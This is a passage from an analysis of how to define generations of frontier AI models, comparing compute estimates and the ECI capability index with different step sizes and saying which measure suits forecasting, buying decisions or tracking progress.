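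In Mollick's scheme, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are Gen2, GPT-4.5 is Gen3, and GPT-5 could be either. Astra can't be placed with confidence. The informal calculation from its chips, which assumed a 90-day training run, gave a range of 8 × 10²⁶ to 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the upper limit for Gen3 falls within that range.

A definition based on the ECI needs a step size, which determines which models begin a new generation. With a 10-point step, GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Astra each begin one. With a 20-point step, only GPT-5 does, because it is 24 points above GPT-4 and Astra is 16 points above GPT-5. GPT-4o doesn't begin a new generation with either step.

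OpenAI's names are no substitute for a definition. GPT-5.5 scores 158.7 and GPT-5.5 Instant scores 143.6, which is lower than the original GPT-5.

### Which measure to use

Total training compute is the best measure for forecasting how many chips, how much power and how much money AI training will need. Pretraining compute leaves out a growing share of that total. Effective compute is misleading for this purpose because better methods raise it without using more electricity. Total parameters mainly help in estimating how much memory a company needs to run a model.

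Customers comparing products should look at capability measured at the price and reasoning setting they would use. Results on the relevant tasks matter more than an overall index. A software company, for example, might reasonably choose Fable 5.1 over Astra even though Astra leads the ECI.

The ECI is the best of the five quantities for tracking progress over several years, so it is the best basis for defining a generation, as long as its users state the step size. Effective compute can then help explain how much of the progress came from better methods and how much from more compute, but estimates of r vary too much for a precise answer.
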